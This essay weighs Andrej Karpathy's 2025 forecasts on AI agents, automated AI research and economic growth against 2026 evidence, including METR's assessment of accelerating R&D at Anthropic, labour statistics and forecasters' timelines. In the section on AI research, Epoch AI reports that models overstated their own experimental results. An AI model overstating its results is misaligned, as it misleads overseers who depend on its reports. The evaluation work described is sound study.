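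Karpathy also wrote that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift" while a sliver of them experience "the vertigo of the curve going vertical" (quoted in Fowler, 2026, *Fragments*). Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software, uses free chatbots to see what most people see, and finds that their unreliability makes them much less useful. The first two rows of Karpathy's table therefore describe a technology that has spread slowly, as he predicted, while the last two describe one that is improving much faster than he predicted. Outsiders can check the slow spread more easily than the fast improvement.

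### What he withdrew, kept and left alone

| October 2025 claim | What he said later | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents are little use on unusual code | An agent improved a version of nanochat (March) | Withdrawn |
| Progress in coding tools is gradual | December was not "progress as usual" (February) | Withdrawn |
| Models' weakness at new code delays automated AI research | All leading laboratories will automate much of it (March) | Abandoned in practice |
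| Agents write bloated code | Their code can be "gross", though it works (April) | Kept |
| People have to supervise | "Right now the agents are like interns" (April) | Kept, for now |
| Agents fit to replace an employee are about ten years away | Nothing direct | Not revisited |
| Growth stays at about 2 percent | Nothing direct | Not revisited |

In October 2025 Karpathy's standard for a real agent was an intern, and six months later he was calling existing agents interns. This is the closest he has come to reopening his ten-year estimate, but he meant that someone has to oversee their work. His example was an app of his that sold credits. The agent had matched customers to their payments by email address, so anyone who logged in with one address and paid with another would have lost what they bought.

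He also gave a harder case, microGPT, a complete miniature language model in one short file. While writing it, he repeatedly asked models to simplify the code, and they couldn't. He said it felt "like pulling teeth". He had made the same complaint about nanochat, so his opinion of agents as authors of careful, compact code had not changed, although his opinion of them as workers had. He thought nothing fundamental prevented improvement and the laboratories hadn't trained for it yet.

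Karpathy has been silent on economic growth. His nearest remark comes at the end of the January post, where he asks how much of society is "bottlenecked by digital knowledge work". In the Sequoia talk he mentions neither his ten-year estimate for agents nor the 2 percent growth figure. In a Hacker News discussion that onurkanbkrc started, one programmer asked whether more programmers would make the economy grow at all, "or should we get real jobs". When Patel reposted the growth argument in June 2026, some people asked whether Karpathy still believed it. He does not answer these questions in any of the statements described here.

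His silence doesn't mean he has changed his mind. The 2 percent forecast was about AI more capable than any that existed in October 2025, so better agents alone don't contradict it. The ten-year estimate is different because he based it on a feeling for how long the remaining problems would take, and he has since been surprised by how quickly the models overcame one of the largest.

### Whether a threshold fits smooth change

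A smooth improvement in a tool can easily cause a sudden change in how people use it. A stark transition in one month may therefore not be the "discrete jump" that Karpathy had told Patel to be suspicious of, even though it looks like one.

Suppose that doing a job by hand costs 1, and that instructing an agent, paying for it and checking its work costs *c*. The agent succeeds with probability *s*, and after a failure the programmer does the job by hand. Delegating then costs *c* + (1 − *s*) on average, which is less than 1 only if

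*s* > *c*

A programmer for whom *c* is one half should switch from doing everything by hand to delegating everything as the agent's success rate rises from 45 to 55 percent. The switch is even sharper for long jobs. If the agent fails on 8 percent of steps and that rate halves three times, its chance of finishing a 20-step job rises from 19 percent to 44, 67 and then 82 percent. The programmer would switch to delegating these jobs between the second figure and the third, even though the failure rate fell at a constant pace.

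METR's measurements suggest that something like this happened. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs models on the same tasks and estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR first estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. That is two and a half doublings, well ahead of the old trend. OpenAI's GPT-5, released between the two, had a horizon of a little over two hours, so growth had sped up without a sudden jump.

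METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete 80 percent of the time. Opus 4.5, which helped persuade Karpathy to stop correcting his agents, was not measurably more dependable by this measure than its recent predecessors, at 27 minutes. But it could complete much longer tasks about half the time, which is very useful to someone who can recognise a failure and try again.

A threshold in programming is therefore compatible with Karpathy's smooth curve. He had expected jobs to pass the hiring test at different times, and his point about verifiable work gives a reason why they would. If programming passes in one year, accounting in another and architecture later still, the total across the economy can be smooth even if each job passes abruptly.

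The weakness in this argument is that the crossings could happen close together. Electric motors changed one factory at a time, whereas a new language model becomes available to every office on the same day, and a better one is better at many jobs at once. Regulation, habit and the time it takes to reorganise a company can still spread out the effects, but then the smoothness comes only from slow diffusion, not from the technology. Karpathy's four groups show that diffusion was still slow in October 2026. They also show how much unused ability had built up in the meantime, which is close to the "overhang" that he had told Patel a jump would require.

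### Scoring the hiring test

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in the same month as the interview, comes closest to measuring whether agents pass Karpathy's hiring test, though no single measurement settles the question. They gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, including architecture, video and game design, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

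In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. By the rule *s* > *c*, a client in October 2025 gained from trying an agent first only if instructing, paying and checking it cost less than a fortieth of the professional's fee. Now these steps can cost up to two-fifths of the fee, which is enough for a thorough check.

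Many of these projects end in a drawing or a video instead of text, so they also bear on Karpathy's complaint that agents handled images and sound poorly. But the best agent failed on three projects in five, and a freelancer with that record would soon run out of clients. On this kind of work, the agent has not reached the first nine (90% reliability) in what Karpathy calls the march of nines.

On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published the results of a stricter test, based on its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff graded six recent models by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and none met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a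 contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters more for the hiring test than the averages do. An 82 percent employee who knows which fifth of the work is weak can ask for help with it, but if the employee thinks it is all good, a manager has to check everything. The January complaint that agents don't manage their own confusion therefore still applied ten months and several models later.

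METR's time horizons are less useful for this purpose. METR's estimate passed ten hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but METR warned that the figure was very uncertain because the model had nearly exhausted the tasks. Those tasks are also well specified and scored by a program, the kind of work Karpathy expects agents to master first. By November METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on such tasks about twice as fast as in the 19 months up to the interview. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who reviewed the year's evidence in July, lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. He points to experiments that try to measure it directly, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

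Scores on computer-use tests have risen a great deal. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 completed 75 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a set of jobs in ordinary desktop programs, against about 72 percent for people. The model OpenAI had released three months earlier completed 47 percent. In April, Karpathy still found clicking through other companies' settings pages a nuisance. He told Sequoia that writing his restaurant-menu app, MenuGen, had been easy, and the trouble was connecting its payments, logins and web address through those pages. He wanted the companies to offer text instructions that an agent could follow, which would solve much of the problem without better computer use. His proposed test was whether he could ask for MenuGen and get a working website without touching anything.

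Continual learning has progressed least, and developers have mostly worked around the lack of it. Karpathy has agents compile the articles he reads into a private wiki with summaries, links and notes on contradictions. He also took an early interest in "claws", agents that run permanently on their owner's computer and keep some memory between tasks. According to Honovich's *Karpathy's Third AI Paradigm And How Axamy Is Delivering on It*, Karpathy now describes AI as a "persistent, asynchronous entity" that works "alongside teams of humans", with access to the whole organisation's tools and information. That is almost the colleague he described to Patel, but its memory consists of notes that it must look up. These designs still lack the nightly distillation into the weights that he thought people rely on. The Remote Labor Index, Epoch's trial and METR's tasks all start an agent afresh on each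 job, so they can't show whether it would work better in its sixth month than in its first.

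## AI research and the economy in 2026

Karpathy expected AI to keep speeding up its own development without a visible break in the trend, and the economy to keep growing at its usual rate. By December 2026, progress had sped up sharply inside at least one AI company, while American economic statistics still looked fairly ordinary.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI. Anthropic was preparing to go public. During those weeks its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

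Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to build a model), staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

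| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Main estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure when other companies were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the speed-up would not be real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its scores the better guide. Either way, the index covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the top of many of them.

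In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

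Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement to an uncomfortable degree. One reason to trust it is that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes models that Anthropic has not released.

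### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in training compute. METR thought, however, that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers told it of "signs of life".

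Some of the recent speedup in AI progress has a more ordinary explanation than an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had sped up since 2023, and that two straight lines fitted them best, a steeper one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

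Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, 11 months into METR's 19-month comparison period. If its models improved at the slow rate before that and at the fast rate since, progress after October 2025 would be 1.4 to 1.6 times the comparison period's average, even without help from AI. That is an upper limit, because the one-off jump also fell in the comparison period and raises its average. This effect could therefore explain only part of a 1.9-fold speed-up. METR listed an unusually slow earlier period as one of the ways it might be wrong.

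If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her account, a model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so the growth rates of the two add up:

*g* = *g*<sub>compute</sub> + *g*<sub>methods</sub>

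If *g* doubles while compute grows as before, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

*k* = 2 + *g*<sub>compute</sub> / *g*<sub>methods</sub>

Methods then have to improve *k* times as fast as before, where *k* is 3 if methods and compute used to grow equally fast, and 2.5 if methods grew twice as fast as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the exact figure is uncertain. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of researchers' work, so that work has to speed up by a factor of *k*², or four to nine. She raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

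Anthropic's staff have informally estimated that AI makes them about 12 times faster, though METR's surveys have shown that technical people readily overestimate such gains. METR's Kwa (2026) instead used the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers produce, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with him.

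Cotra's arithmetic partly supports Karpathy. If making people's work ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, the rest of the process limits the gain, much as Karpathy said happened with compilers and search engines. But he gave no example of an earlier tool that had doubled the pace of a whole field within about a year.

Cotra's arithmetic leaves open whether AI's help to researchers will keep growing. Because ideas get harder to find, AI has to speed researchers up by more and more just to hold the new pace. If its help levelled off, progress would drift back towards the old rate and the past year would look like a temporary speed-up. If each new model helps more than the last by a wide enough margin, the pace keeps rising, and Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration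 over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for this kind of acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing. The first, on 26 October, warned that the company might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. A week later Anthropic added that this had already happened once and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the November version, Anthropic based its decision on its general pace and on what it expected of future models, rather than on observations of its existing models.

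The policy defines the threshold as a year in which AI improves as much as it would in two years at the baseline pace. Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. This test is stricter than METR's comparison with the average of 19 earlier months, so a measured speed-up of about two does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra nevertheless reads METR's report as showing that it has.

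Anthropic and its evaluator, METR, had already disagreed about the summer's acceleration. Anthropic put it at "less than a factor of 2" in its August risk report, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

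Expectations are worth considering because benchmark trends reflect only past research. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. The announcement is evidence of what well-informed insiders believe, but readers cannot test those beliefs.

### Good at experiments, weak at choosing them

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, reports how much AI helps the company's engineers and researchers. By May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced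 four times as much as they would have without AI.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small network. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic also tried to test judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's choice better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' choice was judged better only about 20 percent of the time. On those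 figures, Claude would beat the researcher on more than half of all decisions only if over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were wrong turns.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of how well models plan experiments. It used eight open-ended research tasks with a fixed budget of 40 hours on a powerful chip. The model chose each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. The standard for each task was the best attempt among 24 recruited human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score with 2.3 times less computing power (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run.

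Whether these results follow Karpathy's smooth curve or show a turning point in research ability in December 2025 depends on the measure. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since, while the quality of their final results kept doubling every 14.6 months without a break. Both trends can be true because a small lead in quality can mean a large lead in efficiency. If each doubling of computing power adds five points to the score, an agent that finishes only five points ahead of the expert could have matched the expert with half the computing power.

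Choosing what to study is harder for the models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals where experienced researchers largely agreed on which was better. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent and another researcher would be expected to reach about 77 percent. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by models from the literature as of 2025, with what people published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete methods.

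METR added open-ended work to its time-horizon tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

Epoch AI set the hardest task of this kind in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July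 by Kirgis and colleagues, describes a test in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

One method and two questions are a small sample, but the results across all these tests are consistent enough to explain how progress could double while the models fail at invention. Anthropic argues that "AI is rarely advanced by 'eureka!' moments" and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. On that view, models can greatly speed up a lab's research before they produce an important idea of their own. But incremental work still depends on large ideas, and if people keep producing those at the old rate, the faster incremental work may run out of things to improve.

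### Output, jobs and data centres

The American economy grew by about 2 percent in 2025, as Karpathy would have predicted, but AI spending contributed an unusually large share of that growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4 percent of GDP, accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. He added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

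Furman's figure also leaves out imports. When an American company buys a foreign chip, statisticians add the purchase to GDP as investment and then subtract it as an import, so building a data centre adds much less to American GDP than it costs. For this reason, Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, concluded that AI investment had contributed almost nothing to American growth in 2025.

Neither calculation measures whether AI makes people more productive. Investment in a category adds to GDP growth by roughly its share of GDP times its own growth rate, so a category that makes up 4 percent of GDP and grows by 25 percent in a year adds one percentage point. If companies spend the same amount the next year, the category adds nothing to growth, even though they are still building data centres at the record pace. A lasting rise in growth has to come from what people do with the equipment.

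The evidence for Andrej Karpathy's claim that the intelligence explosion is already under way is thin. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in February 2026 that US output per hour had risen by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the decade before, and credited AI with some of the gain. But he had assumed strong growth in the last quarter, and the government soon put that growth much lower in its first estimate. One good year would be weak evidence anyway, since productivity growth also jumps when companies produce more without hiring.

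AI companies' sales have grown much faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had seen. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold, becoming a larger part of the total and pulling up the average. Karpathy's weighted sum left out this effect, which appears here within one industry. The industry's sales are still a small share of a $30 trillion economy, and they don't measure how much customers gain.

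The labour market had weakened somewhat by the end of 2026. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* put unemployment at 4.0 percent and described hiring as stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with well over a million layoffs of all kinds in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction tied to data centres employed 319,000 more people than its earlier trend implied. So far, building AI has probably created more American jobs than companies say they have cut because of it.

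The layoff count excludes hiring that companies skipped because of AI, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman saw AI holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

### Call centres and radiologists

Karpathy named call centres as the first test, with AI taking about 80 percent of the calls. He also wanted to see whether companies would cut too many jobs and rehire some people. If call volume stayed the same, 20 of every 100 workers would still be taking calls. At most 16 more would be supervising, if each oversaw five AI systems that each did one person's work. Employment would fall by 64 to 80 percent.

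In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that global call center employment had fallen 5.3 percent since its peak in December 2023, or a little under 2 percent a year (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The drop started in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. Even if employment would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, it is only about a tenth lower than it would have been. For AI to be taking 80 percent of calls already, the number of calls would have had to rise more than fourfold.

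Outsourcing firms in the Philippines, which handle calls for many Western companies, are still hiring. The Straits Times reported in November, in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, that the country's contact centres and other outsourcing firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, or roughly 3 percent, according to the industry association. That count includes many office jobs other than answering calls. Some of the jobs may also have moved there from richer countries, so the Philippine industry could have grown while the world's shrank.

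Karpathy's guess about rehiring had a precedent in Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had boasted of replacing hundreds of customer service agents with AI. It began recruiting people again in 2025, before the interview, because quality had suffered. Revelio found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who leave call centres find other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for lower pay. So far, call centre work, the easiest to automate on Karpathy's list, has changed in the direction he predicted and at a speed that fits a timeline of a decade or more.

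Radiology has changed little. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places for new radiologists that year and that the average radiologist earned about $520,000. She cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Software that did all of that work without taking any of their time would let the same radiologists do at most 56 percent more of their other work (1 / 0.64), and cheaper scans tend to make doctors order more of them. This supports Karpathy's view that radiology was a poor test case and shows how slowly a strong tool for one task can change a whole job.

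### How forecasters moved

People who follow AI research closely shortened their forecasts in the autumn of 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, reported that all its forecasters now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

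Their main evidence was the estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, so their revision does not independently confirm METR's finding. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, also uses Anthropic's internal data.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 |
| Todd, November 2026 | AI leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
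| Todd, November 2026 | AI does nearly all of that research | End of 2027 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents can replace an employee | About 2035 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The last two rows are medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), among people asked to assume that it happens this century. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. Superforecasters had underestimated recent progress the most in Todd's scoring, which is a reason to move their date earlier, though a record on short-range questions may not carry over to a forecast 20 years out.

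The forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 partly because they answer different questions. Someone could consistently expect AI to run most AI research by 2028 but need two more decades to outdo the best lawyers, architects and accountants at their whole jobs. The forecasters disagree about how quickly skill at AI research will turn into skill at those jobs. Even Erdil, whose median is 2040, does not rule out an intelligence explosion before 2029.

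### What later figures would show

A laboratory doubling its pace while the economy grows at 2 percent fits Karpathy's expectations, since he thinks self-improvement is nothing new and technologies spread slowly. It also fits the first year or two of a takeoff, when AI would transform the work of a few thousand researchers before it changed much else. Anthropic takes the possibility of an explosion very seriously, but it makes nearly the same point as Karpathy. It writes that recursive improvement alone "does not suggest an immediate change in how industrial production occurs", since more intelligence cannot shorten the decades it takes doctors to learn what a drug does.

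This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how long the two paths could look alike. Suppose AI now adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, and that this contribution doubles every year on one path and grows by 20 percent a year on the other.

| Years from now | Contribution if it doubles yearly | Contribution if it grows 20% yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points | 0.24 points |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
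| 3 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 0.50 |

US economic growth often changes by half a percentage point from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, so nobody could tell these paths apart in the first two years. By the fourth year the difference would be clear. If AI started from a smaller contribution, the difference would take longer to appear, and an investment boom or a recession could hide it for another year or two.

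Research figures should arrive sooner. If METR or someone else repeats the Anthropic measurement in late 2027 and finds the pace still about twice the old rate or lower, the speed-up was probably a one-time gain. A pace of three or four times the old rate would mean that it was compounding. The repeat would need harder tasks, because benchmarks that models have nearly exhausted cannot show this. The result would also be more convincing if Anthropic redacted less. It would also help to run tests like Epoch AI's with new human methods that the models have not read about. If a model matched one of those methods without help, that would remove the main reason to think that people's ideas still set the pace.

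The most useful economic measure is output per hour in businesses that use AI but do not build it, because data-centre spending does not inflate it. A collapse in call-centre jobs would not decide between Karpathy and the people who expect a takeoff, because they all predict that AI will eventually take most of the calls. They differ on whether many occupations would change at about the same time. If employment fell within a few years in accounting, design and programming as well as in customer service, while output in those fields kept rising, the changes would no longer be averaging out into steady growth as Karpathy expects.
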